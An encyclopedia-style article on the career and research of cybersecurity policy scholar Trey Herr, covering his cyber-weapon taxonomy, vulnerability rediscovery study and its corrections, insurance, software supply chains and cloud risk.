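# Trey Herr: career and work in cybersecurity policy

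## George Washington University and first work on malware, to 2016

Trey Herr is an American political scientist who studies malicious software, software flaws, cloud computing and the role of technology companies in international security. From July 2019 until about the end of 2025, he led the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, a program on cybersecurity and geopolitics at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. As of 2026, the Atlantic Council lists him as a former senior director, and he remains a nonresident senior fellow there. In much of his writing, he starts with how a piece of software or an attack works and then considers which law or policy could apply to it. This makes his work useful to officials who have to write rules for software they cannot analyze themselves.

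According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Herr took a bachelor's degree in theatre and political science at Northwestern University, then a master's degree and a doctorate in political science at George Washington University. (In 2021 the security conference Swiss Cyber Storm listed his bachelor's degree as musical theatre.) He also worked with the US Department of Defense on a method for assessing the risk from information security threats. As a doctoral student he did research at George Washington's Cyber Security Policy and Research Institute (CSPRI) on malicious software written by states and the criminal markets for its parts. He also held a fellowship at the think tank New America, where he studied how insurers assess risk when they sell cover against security failures.

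Four terms recur in this work. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take control of a computer system. It usually depends on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed.

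In *Cyber Weapons and Export Control* (2015), Herr and the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig use the Love Letter virus of 2000 to show that a vulnerability can be an intended feature rather than a programmer's mistake. Microsoft had designed Windows to hide file extensions it recognized. The virus's author exploited this by naming the program LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs, which looked to the recipient like a text document.

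### The PrEP framework

*PrEP*, the earliest paper that CSPRI lists for Herr, appeared in the *Journal of Information Warfare* in 2014 and proposed defining a cyber weapon by the parts of its code. Lawyers and officials were arguing about "cyber war" with little agreement on what a weapon made of code would be. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, defined such a weapon by its effects. Herr and Rosenzweig later objected that this comes too late, since anyone deciding whether to build, sell, stockpile or ban a tool has to classify it before it has had any effect.

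The name stands for propagation method, exploit and payload. CSPRI's *PrEP* summary defines the propagation method as how the code gets into a target system, such as through an infected USB stick or an email attachment. The exploit compromises software on that system. The payload is the code that does what the attacker wants, such as stealing password files or deleting documents.

The 2015 paper with Rosenzweig distinguishes propagation methods by scale, or how many computers they can reach, and by specificity, or how many of those computers the attacker cares about. A criminal assembling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, wants large scale and cares little which machines are in it. A spy wants a few particular machines and benefits from limiting the malware's spread, because malware that spreads less is harder to detect.

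Herr and Rosenzweig distinguish exploits from payloads because people make and trade them differently. Many writers blur the two by using "exploit" as a verb for the whole break-in. A programmer writes an exploit to fit the target software, so anyone who wants to get into that software can use it, and sellers have quoted prices in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A programmer writes a payload to produce one effect, and adapting it to produce another takes more work.

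They use Stuxnet as their example, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet or to the plant's other machines, so the attackers needed two ways to spread the malware. Stuxnet used at least five techniques to spread across the local network. In one, an infected machine sent a clean one a specially formatted print request that planted Stuxnet's code instead of printing anything. USB sticks carried the code to the isolated machines. The network request and the USB stick are propagation methods, and the code that used a flaw in the Windows print software is an exploit.

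Stuxnet's payload had several modules. One changed the centrifuges' speed, and another opened and closed the valves that controlled the flow of uranium gas. A third fed normal-looking readings to the control software so that the staff would not notice the changes. This deception was essential because the damage came from metal fatigue and took months to build up.

Stuxnet is a cyber weapon under PrEP because it has all three parts and its developers designed the payload to destroy. Destruction here includes digital damage, such as deleting data or disrupting a critical network service, but not spying. Herr and Rosenzweig compare using software to steal data with stealing paper files, and they think a definition that included espionage would be too broad to use. Their definition therefore excludes most of what states do to one another online. Herr's *A Brief Guide to the Weapons of Cyberconflict*,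 written for general readers in the magazine *Slate*, plays down exploding power plants and describes "a conflict over information".

Payloads that arrive in pieces are harder to classify. Attackers often begin by installing a small program that fetches and runs whatever they send next. This program is not a weapon under PrEP because it destroys nothing, but its operator can make it one in minutes by sending a module that wipes disks. PrEP was meant to classify tools before their use, which nobody can do reliably in this case. *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems*, another article in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, comes closer to covering it. The article divides a weapon into cooperating modules and adds the infrastructure through which attackers update them after they reach the target.

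In 2011 researchers at Lockheed Martin published the "kill chain", which treats an attack as a series of steps and identifies the points where a defender can interrupt it. Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected in *The Cyber Kill Chain Has Killed Your Defensive Strategy* (2016) that attackers reorder the steps, skip some and automate others. Herr's PrEP scheme avoids this common complaint because it describes the tool and makes no claim about the order of events, but this also makes it less useful to a defender deciding where to intervene.

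### Export control and dual-use tools

Herr and Rosenzweig tested the PrEP framework against American export law, which already classifies goods before anyone uses them. The Department of Commerce licenses exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, through its Commerce Control List, and the State Department licenses exports of military goods through the US Munitions List. They would have counted it against PrEP if matching the framework to these rules had produced strange results.

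They treat each part differently. A propagation method such as a botnet is infrastructure, and building one is already a crime, so an export license would add little and seizure would work better. They regard exploits as fully dual-use, because penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weak points, use the same exploits as thieves and spies. An exploit becomes recognizably malicious only when someone combines it with a propagation method or a payload. Exploits therefore belong on the Commerce list, although the paper leaves open how a rule for them would be worded.

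Herr and Rosenzweig place destructive payloads on the Munitions List. A security tester can show that a system is vulnerable by breaking into it and has no reason to damage the client's machines, so they see no commercial use for destructive code, with a few exceptions such as software for wiping old computers. Payloads that destroy nothing go on neither list, which leaves out surveillance products such as Hacking Team's Galileo system. Herr and Rosenzweig acknowledge that repressive governments use such software against dissidents, but argue that the law could cover it only if read unreasonably broadly. Years later, Herr studied the surveillance trade again in research on commercial spyware at the Atlantic Council.

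Metasploit best illustrates the problem of dual use. It is a free and open collection of exploits, payloads and supporting tools that both professional testers and criminals use. It is not malware under PrEP because it has no propagation method, and it is not a weapon because it has no destructive payload. But it contains many exploits, so Herr and Rosenzweig concede that the whole package might need a license and leave the decision to the Commerce Department. This is hard to reconcile with their own summary of the law, in which Commerce generally does not control publicly available software.

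The match between PrEP and the law is also weaker evidence than it looks. Herr and Rosenzweig themselves describe the standards for the two lists as imprecise and partly circular, and a framework can easily match standards that loose. The paper is more persuasive as a way to ask which part of a tool a rule targets.

That question was being debated in 2015. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had adopted language on "intrusion software", and in May the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put it into effect. The Wassenaar definition covered software that extracts or changes data (roughly, a payload) and software that diverts a program into running outside instructions (roughly, an exploit). The American draft covered the systems and know-how for making, operating and delivering payloads and exploits, but did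 not directly control either one.

Herr and Rosenzweig doubted that this would work because code crosses borders too easily. They expected the rule to favor established companies and penalize independent researchers, whose reports of vulnerabilities help software makers fix them. They saw some leverage over American defense contractors, who depend on federal money. But they concluded that export control may well not be the best way to restrain either states or criminals. Herr took up the Wassenaar rules again in a 2016 paper for CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict.

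### The milware study

Because PrEP could sort tools by their parts, it might also help sort them by author. In *Milware*, Herr and Armbrust set out to distinguish state-written code by features that an analyst could check, because policy people tended to assume that states simply write better malware. They used "milware" for code written by states and "malware" only for everyone else's, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

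The university-hosted version of the paper compares two state programs with two criminal ones. The state programs are the code of Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russia, and the code from the attack on Sony. The criminal programs are GameOver Zeus, which stole banking details and ran a botnet, and Tinba, a piece of banking malware of only 20 kilobytes. Herr and Eric Armbrust took the criminal programs apart in a laboratory, released them on a simulated network and set up a decoy to attract the emails that spread them. They did not have the complete state programs, so they examined sections of code from a security company and relied on published reports for the rest.

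They used the comparison to build the MAlicious Software Sophistication (MASS) index. It is based on how the code reaches a victim, how it moves inside the victim's network, how severe a vulnerability it uses and how closely the payload fits the target. On an existing scale for how well an email is tailored to its recipient, the emails used in criminal attacks scored 1 to 3 and those used in state attacks scored 4 to 5. GameOver Zeus and Tinba both relied on Blackhole, a ready-made kit that tries several exploits on a visitor's browser, most of them for flaws that software vendors had already patched. Sandworm's operators sent a PowerPoint file carrying an exploit for one zero-day vulnerability.

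Inside a network, the criminal malware spread to whatever machine was nearest. The Sony attackers seem to have first targeted the administrators' computers, whose passwords would give access to the others. GameOver Zeus installed the same payload everywhere, while the Sony attackers had adapted theirs to Sony's network. Herr and Armbrust interpret these differences as two strategies, in which criminals accept a low success rate across a huge number of victims and states invest in a high rate against a few.

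Four programs are too few to establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Herr and Armbrust chose the samples partly for the clearest possible contrast, and they applied the index to the same programs they had used to create it. Both criminal samples used Blackhole, so the finding about exploits is based on little more than one observation. The account of how the Sony attackers moved is inferred from their tools. Herr and Armbrust also thought an insider had probably let those attackers in, so the comparison of emails depends largely on Sandworm.

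One of the four criteria, the severity of the vulnerabilities exploited, does not separate the groups even in this small set. On the standard ten-point severity scale, Sandworm's vulnerability scored 9.3, and those Blackhole exploited ranged from 6 to 9.5. Sandworm's exploit differed because it used a flaw that nobody had patched yet.

Herr and Armbrust called the work a pilot and proposed a larger study of 30 to 40 state samples and 100 to 150 criminal ones. The version of *Milware* (2015) in the proceedings of the New Security Paradigms Workshop draws on a wider collection, but they reverse-engineered only part of it and still warn in the abstract of a "limited dataset". A follow-up, *Making Milware*, presents the index more modestly, as descriptive, qualitative and a "first cut". It also reserves the word milware for the most advanced code that states produce. This makes the claim easier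 to defend but less informative, since advanced code will score as sophisticated whoever wrote it. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), by other researchers, objects to sophistication as the main measure of attackers and turns instead to behavioral profiling as criminal investigators practice it.

The policy half of the paper depends much less on the samples. Security companies publish what they learn about attackers partly to deter them, but Herr and Armbrust point out that a government has little to fear from exposure and that no police force can arrest it. State money may also price software makers out of the market for exploits, draw in new sellers and pay for techniques that criminals later copy. These arguments rest on states' legal position and budgets, and would hold even if the MASS index failed altogether. The study did not measure how much state spending has affected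 prices or criminal technique.

### *Cyber Insecurity*

Several of these subjects reappear in *Cyber Insecurity*, a 412-page collection that Herr edited with Richard M. Harrison of the American Foreign Policy Council. Rowman & Littlefield published it in October 2016, after Herr had moved to a fellowship at Harvard. Its twenty chapters are divided into four sections, on securing data and devices, cyber crime, the governance of internet security, and military operations. Herr wrote the introductory chapter of each section with a colleague, and the other sixteen chapters each address one policy problem.

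Herr also co-wrote two of the sixteen chapters, "Disrupting Malware Markets" with Ryan Ellis and "Countering the Proliferation of Malware" with Rosenzweig. Other chapters cover the safety of connected cars, encryption and the government's purchase of zero-days. Several are about who should bear the cost of insecure software. Jane Chong, who announced *Cyber Insecurity* (2016) on the website Lawfare, wrote about the legal liability of software vendors, and other chapters cover insurance and laws that make companies report breaches.

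*Military Review* recommended the book to all members of the armed forces, and the *Harvard Law Review* praised it as a manual for policymakers, though both quotes come from the bookseller's listing, which used them to sell copies. James (2017) reviewed it in the *Journal of Strategic Security*. Aitel was much more critical and found the quality uneven. He admired Robert M. Lee's chapter on industrial control systems but attacked Mailyn Fidler's on zero-days.

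Alongside the abuse, Aitel argued that when a government announces that certain vulnerabilities are too dangerous to keep and must go to the software's maker for repair, sellers learn which ones are most valuable and the price of the next one rises. He also argued that a single government buyer would not save money, because sellers would charge more for giving up their other customers. Aitel had a stake in the question because his firm sold tools for simulating attacks. He did not discuss any of Herr's own chapters.

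## Harvard and Microsoft, 2016 to 2019

After his doctorate, Herr became a postdoctoral fellow in the Cyber Security Project of Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. New America's *2016-2017 Cybersecurity Fellows* places him there that academic year, with "The Malware Economy" as his subject, and he still signed work as a Belfer fellow in October 2017. According to Swiss Cyber Storm, his research at Harvard covered the spread of malware, cyber insurance and the role of non-state actors in governing cybersecurity. He was also a visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, where he worked on international cybersecurity and risk. The Atlantic Council's *Trey Herr* page describes the Hoover post as nonresident, and neither source dates it.

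In the main study from these years, *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris tried to measure the rate of vulnerability rediscovery, in which two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability. Schneier is a widely read writer on computer security, and Morris was a Harvard undergraduate. They published one version in July and a substantially corrected one in October.

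### Why the rate matters

Intelligence agencies and police forces use software vulnerabilities to get into the computers of people they are investigating. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability to the software's maker or keep it for their own use. Disclosure leads to a patch, which protects users who install it and gradually ends the government's access. If agencies keep the vulnerability secret, they preserve that access but leave everyone who runs the software exposed to anyone else who finds it.

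The harm from keeping a vulnerability secret therefore depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, and is small if nobody else is likely to find it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and vulnerabilities last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. But a secret vulnerability can also leak. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 used one that had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA).

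Officials had little evidence to rely on. Andy Ozment had found a rate of just under 8 percent in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and a 2013 paper on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for vulnerability reports, gave 4.6 percent for the Chrome browser. Both figures came from research on other questions.

### How the study counted

Herr, Schneier and Morris used records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. They also spoke to Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, but could not get disclosure records from any of them. Most of the data came from public bug trackers, where developers log reported faults. For Android, a Google employee combined records from the public tracker and an internal one and passed on the result.

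Nobody can observe discoveries directly, so Herr and colleagues counted reports. When a second person reports a vulnerability that the developers already know about, the developers may mark the report as a duplicate or credit both finders. The rediscovery rate is the share of vulnerabilities in the sample that have at least one duplicate report. The researchers limited the sample to vulnerabilities rated high or critical, which had better records, but also included medium ones for OpenSSL.

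The count effectively stops when a patch comes out, because there is little reason to report the problem after that. It also depends on developers recording duplicate reports. In 2014 the Finnish company Codenomicon and Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the dataset does not count Heartbleed as a rediscovery, though it is one of the best-known cases.

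### The July paper and its critics

In the July version, which covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, Herr and colleagues concluded that independent parties find 15 to 20 percent of them at least twice within a year. They described this as more than twice the previously reported rate of 1 to 9 percent. They applied their rate to the NSA's secret stock of vulnerabilities and suggested that rediscovery of those the government keeps might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

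That last figure came from several assumptions. Researchers at Columbia University had put the NSA's stock at between 50 and 250 vulnerabilities, and the security company Symantec had counted 54 zero-days in use in 2015. Herr, Schneier and Morris assumed that half of all rediscoveries would be unusable or made by friendly or neutral parties. At a rediscovery rate of 15 percent, outsiders would find about 38 of 250 vulnerabilities. Half of those is 19, or roughly a third of the 54 zero-days Symantec counted. Starting from 50 vulnerabilities, the same steps give about 7 percent. The result depends mostly on the size of the NSA's stock, which nobody outside the government could check.

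The White House was reviewing the VEP at the time. In *Study*, CyberScoop's report on the paper, Herr argued that if the rate was this high, agencies should keep fewer vulnerabilities or face tougher scrutiny of those they kept.

Dave Aitel, who had criticized parts of *Cyber Insecurity* the year before, checked the paper's data the day after publication. On his blog, CyberSecPolitics (2017), he reported looking up the 468 Chrome vulnerabilities that the paper had counted as rediscovered. Most of the duplicates came from fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Google's own fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, files reports automatically and had often reported the same fault several times. Aitel thought only about 45 of the 468 were real rediscoveries, which would put Chrome's rediscovery rate at 1.3 percent.

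He was right about the error, but his own figure is probably too low. He counted as real only the duplicates with a CVE number, an identifier from the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, but divided by all 3,397 Chrome records, including those without one. Some real rediscoveries have no CVE number. In December 2010, for example, two unconnected people reported the same Chrome vulnerability ten days apart, and it never received one.

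### What the revision changed

In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes in the paper on July 27, less than a week after announcing it on Lawfare. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database without understanding how ClusterFuzz produced them. They had also presented a thought experiment about the NSA as a finding. No public source describes which vulnerabilities an intelligence agency wants, so they had no basis for applying their rate to the agency's stock of vulnerabilities. The October version of the paper omits the estimate of one third.

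For the revision, they checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and accepted only those from two different parties. They also limited the sample to the stable version of the browser, which most people use. At the Black Hat security conference in late July, Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented interim figures. The rates changed as follows:

| Software | July paper | Black Hat slides | October revision |
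|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 13.8% (468 of 3,397) | 6.2% (108 of 1,739) | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| Firefox | 17.1% | 17.1% | 14.0% (66 of 472) |
| Android | above 21% | 21.9% | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
| OpenSSL | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.5% (2 of 57) |
| All | 15–20% within a year | 10.1% | 12.7% (340 of 2,679) |

Herr and his co-authors called the new results largely in line with the old ones. That is true in that 12.7 percent is still above the earlier estimates, but the new results no longer include the claim of "more than twice" or the only number that tied the study to government secrets. Chrome's rate fell by more than half and then rose by more than two thirds in about three months, as the team changed which records it included and what it counted as a duplicate. The 10.8 percent figure is best read as the result of one reasonable set of rules.

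The remaining disagreement was over fuzzers. The revision still counts a rediscovery when ClusterFuzz and an outsider find the same vulnerability, on the grounds that attackers can run fuzzers too. Aitel continued to object on CyberSecPolitics that fuzzers were inflating the numbers. Counting these rediscoveries makes sense for a company deciding what to patch first. It is harder to defend for a government's secret stock of vulnerabilities, because people looking for vulnerabilities to exploit have good reason to search where fuzzers find little.

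Android has the highest rediscovery rate and is the hardest to check, because outsiders can see the identifiers and dates but not Google's internal reports. Aitel found that almost all the Android duplicates he examined were in Stagefright, the system's media library, and suspected that they also came from fuzzers. Herr and his co-authors found no sign of automatic duplicates and argued that several of the Stagefright cases were real rediscoveries.

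### What the data cannot show about secret vulnerabilities

The study measures how often people who report vulnerabilities find the same ones, but VEP decisions depend on how often adversaries find the vulnerabilities an agency keeps secret. Some differences make the measured rate too low for that purpose, since criminals and spies do not report what they find, and a secret vulnerability has no patch to end the period in which others might discover it. Other differences make the rate too high. Vulnerabilities that several people report are probably easier to find, and bounty hunters sometimes submit the same one under different names. Researchers also pick up hints from one another about where to look, so not every second discovery is independent.

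Patching also affects the study's findings on timing. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after more than six months. But most reported vulnerabilities have been fixed by then, and later rediscoveries aren't counted, so these figures don't show that a vulnerability is safe once it has stayed secret for half a year.

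The October paper includes one small piece of evidence from a government's actual stock of vulnerabilities. Someone else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in the NSA material leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Herr and his co-authors warn against relying on that 20 percent figure because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the leak represents. They concede that they cannot make a strong claim about intelligence agencies, but they still urge policymakers to reconsider the standards for disclosure, a recommendation that now depends as much on the risk of theft as on their estimated rate of rediscovery.

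### The comparison with RAND

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published a few months before the July paper by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had reported a much lower figure. Ablon and Bogart had access to 207 exploits that a private group, which they call BUSBY, had developed or bought between 2002 and 2016. For each year, they calculated the share of exploits removed because their vulnerabilities had become public. The median was 5.76 percent. For 90-day periods the median was 0.87 percent, and for the whole 14 years the share was about 40 percent.

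The two datasets differ in ways that would produce a gap even if neither team had made errors. BUSBY's vulnerabilities were good enough to build working exploits from, and its researchers kept them private. Chrome's were whatever people chose to report, and some may not be exploitable. RAND counted a vulnerability as found only when it became public, so it missed any that another government had discovered and kept secret. RAND's sample is closer to what a state might hold, but it is small and remains confidential. Herr, Schneier and Morris published their data, which is how Aitel found the mistake.

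Suppose an agency holds 100 secret vulnerabilities. Others would find about 6 of them in a year at RAND's rate, and 15 to 20 at the rate implied by the July paper. At the October paper's overall rate of 12.7 percent, they would find about 13, compared with 11 at Chrome's rate and 22 at Android's. These numbers are rough, because the 12.7 percent is a total for the whole dataset "without regard for time" and not strictly a yearly rate.

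The gap may also be smaller than it looks. In a separate analysis of the 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability becomes public, assuming a constant risk. That is 13 or 14 losses per 100 in a year, more than twice their headline figure. The headline figure covers a wider group, including exploits whose status they could not determine, and takes the median across years. The higher number is more relevant to an official deciding about a newly found vulnerability. It may be close to the October paper's 13 only by coincidence, since the two studies measure different things.

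Knowing the exact rediscovery rate would not settle what the VEP should do. Ablon and Bogart point out that rediscovery may be rare because software contains so many vulnerabilities that two people seldom find the same one. In that case, disclosing one protects users only modestly, because attackers can find another. But even at a low rate, one rediscovered vulnerability in widely used software can do great damage. Whatever the exact figures, Herr told CyberScoop, "Ten more zero days a year is a serious security issue."

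CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, cites the study alongside RAND's in its guide to disclosure. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard it is to find vulnerabilities in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome.

### Insurers as private regulators

In other research from this period, Herr asks whether companies can enforce security standards where the state does not. *Cyber insurance and private governance* (Herr, 2021) lists his affiliation as Stanford, although *Regulation & Governance* published it after he had left for the Atlantic Council. He argues that insurers have gained the authority to set and enforce standards of security behavior and appear to have taken over part of the state's role. He compares two explanations, that insurers moved in to make money or that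 the state withdrew.

An insurer can influence a client by asking about security before selling a policy, charging more for poor practice, refusing cover, or making payment conditional on certain precautions. Insurers could reach companies that no regulator inspects, and they have a direct interest in preventing losses they would have to pay for.

The evidence that insurers use this power is weak. Schneier (2019), in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, quotes a study that calls cyber insurance "a weak form of governance at present". The study found that insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into contracts and offered discounts too small to change much, though they did pay for outside help after an attack. Strict terms are difficult to impose because clients who dislike them can go to another insurer. The payment card industry has more power over merchants than insurers have over clients,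 because merchants need access to the card networks and can lose it if they ignore the security rules.

*Insurance and enterprise*, a later study based on interviews about ransomware, offers a reason for this. It argues that insurance exists to support business, and that very strict conditions would hold back both the clients and the insurers' own sales. Insurers therefore put much of their effort into limiting losses after an attack. This is still a form of governance, but it does less to make systems secure.

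Insurers also cover only a small part of the damage. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, compares about $3 billion in American cyber insurance claims in 2023 with an older White House estimate that malicious cyber activity costs $57 billion to $109 billion a year. The gap is too large to be explained by the difference in years. One vulnerability can lead to claims from many clients at once, which makes insurers cautious about taking on risk. FDD wants the government to reinsure them, so the state may have to return as the backer of last resort even in this market.

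### Microsoft

Herr joined Microsoft between October 2017 and July 2019. USENIX, an association for computing researchers, lists his title as senior security strategist. The Atlantic Council (2019), the think tank he joined next, announced that he had worked with Microsoft's global security strategy and diplomacy team on cloud computing, supply chain security, data governance and vulnerability disclosure. Neither description includes publications from this job or specifies which company policies he influenced. Cloud computing and the software supply chain became two of his main subjects at the Council.

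## Directing the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, 2019 to 2025

On July 18, 2019, the Atlantic Council announced that Herr was joining from Microsoft as director of its Cyber Statecraft Initiative. The Initiative publishes research on where technology, markets and international security meet, and brings engineers, officials and users together to discuss it. In 2019 its subjects included supply chains, financial risk and the training of new policy specialists. It was then part of the Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, and remained so in February 2022, when Herr, still its director, testified to the Senate. The Council later moved it to the Digital Forensic Research Lab, and its *Cyber Statecraft Initiative* page now lists it as one of five units in the Technology Programs. By early 2025 Herr's title was senior director.

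Most of the Initiative's publications were joint work, and Herr's share in them varied. He is the first of four authors on the main supply chain report and the second author on the main spyware report. Four colleagues wrote the main report on cloud computing.

### Software supply chains

Programmers build their products largely out of other people's code, and users install whatever updates the vendor sends them. An attacker who tampers with one of these components or updates can reach everyone who relies on it. In *Breaking Trust*, Herr, Lee and colleagues (2020) collected 115 public cases from the previous ten years. Some were attacks, in which someone had inserted malicious code into software on its way to a target, and the rest were disclosures of vulnerabilities that would have made such an attack possible. The team left out vulnerabilities that would only make a payload more harmful,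 so the dataset covers ways into a system. Herr had made the same distinction between access and payload in the PrEP framework.

The team found the cases by searching news articles, industry reports and researchers' write-ups by hand. For each case, they recorded whose code was involved, how the attacker could change it and how the changed version reached its victims. *Breaking Trust* calls the result a lower bound and claims no statistical significance, because many attacks never become public and security companies give the Global South little attention. It also says it draws no conclusions about how frequent such attacks are, yet it concludes that they became "only more common and effective" over the decade. The dataset cannot show this, because growing press interest in supply chains would produce the same pattern.

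States were behind 27 of the cases, including eleven by China and five by Russia. Eight of the Chinese attacks spread through hijacked updates, and three of the Russian ones had targets in the energy sector. The 27 appear to include three attacks, among them the Flame malware, that looked like the work of a state but that nobody had traced to a particular one. In slides for a Swiss conference in October 2021, Herr, Loomis and colleagues (2021) raised the count to 117 attacks and 44 disclosures, with states behind at least 32 of the attacks, or about 27 percent. The 2020 report's figure of "almost a quarter" is lower partly because it is a share of attacks and disclosures combined.

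Vendors protect their updates with code signing. The vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and encrypts it with a private key that nobody else should have. The user's computer decrypts the fingerprint with a matching public key, computes its own from the code it received, and compares the two. If they match, nobody has altered the code since the vendor signed it. Attackers usually got around code signing by stealing keys, buying certificates on underground markets for as little as $1,600, or changing the code before the vendor signed it, and seldom by breaking the mathematics.

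The attack on CCleaner, a program for tidying up computers, shows how this works. Attackers took over a developer's account at the company that made it, obtained a valid certificate and put their own code into the installer. They infected more than two million computers, then sent a second, stealthier program only to selected machines at nearly two dozen technology companies. Herr and his co-authors conclude from cases like this that when attackers get in through accounts and build servers, a company could protect its updates by applying its ordinary network security measures more strictly.

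Attacks on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, needed less skill. In February 2020, two accounts uploaded more than 700 malicious packages to the repository for the Ruby programming language, giving them names similar to those of popular packages. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and the malware redirected Bitcoin payments to the attackers. Criminals carried out most attacks of this kind, and developers usually discovered them quickly.

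The report makes 17 recommendations, many of which would make good practice easier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would gather the relevant controls into one supplement to its existing security catalog, and large cloud providers would publish ready-made versions for smaller developers to copy. Congress would give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) at least $25 million a year to support open-source projects. A much stronger proposal would let victims sue the owners of large code repositories and app stores, including GitHub and Google's Play Store, for up to $100,000 per case if the harmful code had not met baseline security practices. The report does not explain how a company that hosts code from millions of strangers would check it all, or how large a repository must be for the rule to apply.

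Herr and his co-authors also build on his work at Harvard by recommending that the NSA and its British counterpart disclose more of the vulnerabilities they know of in code signing and similar protections. If someone stole or rediscovered one of these, users could no longer trust patches for other flaws. This argument for disclosure is stronger than the one in the rediscovery study because it depends on how much damage a single vulnerability could do, so it would hold even if rediscovery were rare.

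The report's general warning looked justified in December 2020, five months after publication, when investigators discovered the Sunburst campaign. Russian hackers had reached US government agencies, partly through a hijacked software update from SolarWinds. Herr and five colleagues published a follow-up on the campaign's lessons in 2021.

### The Log4Shell testimony

A year after Sunburst, Log4j, another widely shared piece of code, caused an emergency. Other software uses this free program to record its activity. One feature let Log4j look up information, including at web addresses, without properly checking the request. Attackers could get a specially written line of text into a log and make the system fetch and run their code, an exploit known as Log4Shell. Like the hiding of file extensions that the Love Letter virus exploited, this was a feature that developers had added on purpose.

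Herr testified about Log4Shell before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on February 8, 2022. The committee also heard from the president of the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, and executives from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. In his written statement for *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, Herr (2022) said, "Open source is not the problem." Proprietary products, including Windows and macOS, also contain a great deal of open-source code. Log4Shell was hard to deal with because developers had built Log4j into other programs, often several layers down, and many organizations did not know they were running it. Herr cited a figure that installing one package brings in an average of eighty others indirectly.

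Herr asked Congress to create an office of six to eight people at CISA to work with open-source developers, who had no clear point of contact in the government. He also wanted CISA to study which pieces of code the whole technology ecosystem depends on, because no single company can see all of those dependencies. His third request was for Congress to spend $20 million to $30 million a year on a center for open-source security, through an amendment then before the House of Representatives. He suggested that some of the money might come from EINSTEIN, CISA's system for detecting intrusions into federal networks, whose value he questioned. He expected federal spending on open-source and supply chain security to pass $100 million a year within three to five years.

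The office and the grants come from *Breaking Trust*, but the proposal to make repository owners liable is missing. Herr also supported software bills of materials, which list the components in a product, but warned that "insight does not yield change". Knowing that a product contains Log4j helps only if someone then updates it.

Herr's own account of Log4j complicates the case for funding. The program had several full-time paid developers, and he thought this might have added to the risk, because they added features on request without understanding how people could abuse them. Money for audits and security tools might have helped, but more money for development in general might have made things worse. The statement also wrongly attributes to the *Breaking Trust* dataset the finding that 29 percent of the most popular open-source projects have a known vulnerability. A list of reported attacks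 and disclosures cannot produce such a figure, and his footnote cites a TechRadar news article.

In February 2023, Herr and several colleagues published a longer report that treats open-source software as infrastructure that, like roads or water pipes, needs steady upkeep between emergencies.

### Cloud computing

Herr's main publication on the cloud as sole author is *Four myths about the cloud*, which the Atlantic Council published in August 2020. The council's *Cloud Security & Policy* page also lists an introductory guide he wrote with Simon Handler and Lily Liu a month later. One of the four myths is that cloud computing poses no supply chain risk. Herr answers that customers are exposed to every decision a provider makes about which hardware to buy and software to run, so one company's business decision can become a security problem for millions of users, including governments. He also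 argues that as more of the world's computing moves to a few companies, attacks become more likely to begin and end inside one provider's network. The provider must then choose between its promises to customers and the demands of its home government.

*Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (2023), by Zuo, Sherman and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument. Herr was not a co-author, but they thank him for his feedback. The paper looks at health care, transport, energy, defense and finance, and describes two features of cloud computing that older systems share only in part. With "compounded dependence", a great many customers rely on the same few components, often without knowing it. With "delegated control and visibility", customers let a provider run their systems and can no longer see how those systems might fail.

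Two outages from late 2020 illustrate the first feature. In November, Amazon added capacity to Kinesis, a service that takes in streams of data, which overloaded the operating system on its servers. The failure spread to Amazon's monitoring and login services, and from there to customers such as the *Washington Post* and New York's transit authority. Amazon had trouble keeping customers informed because its status page used the same login service. In December, a mistake in allotting storage to the service that identifies Google's users took down Gmail, YouTube and Google Drive worldwide for about 45 minutes.

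Buying more capacity from the same provider does not always help. Netflix paid Amazon to spread its traffic over several data centers, but it still went down in 2012 when a storm cut the power to one of them and the system for rerouting traffic also failed. Using two providers may not help either if both rely on the same software or chips.

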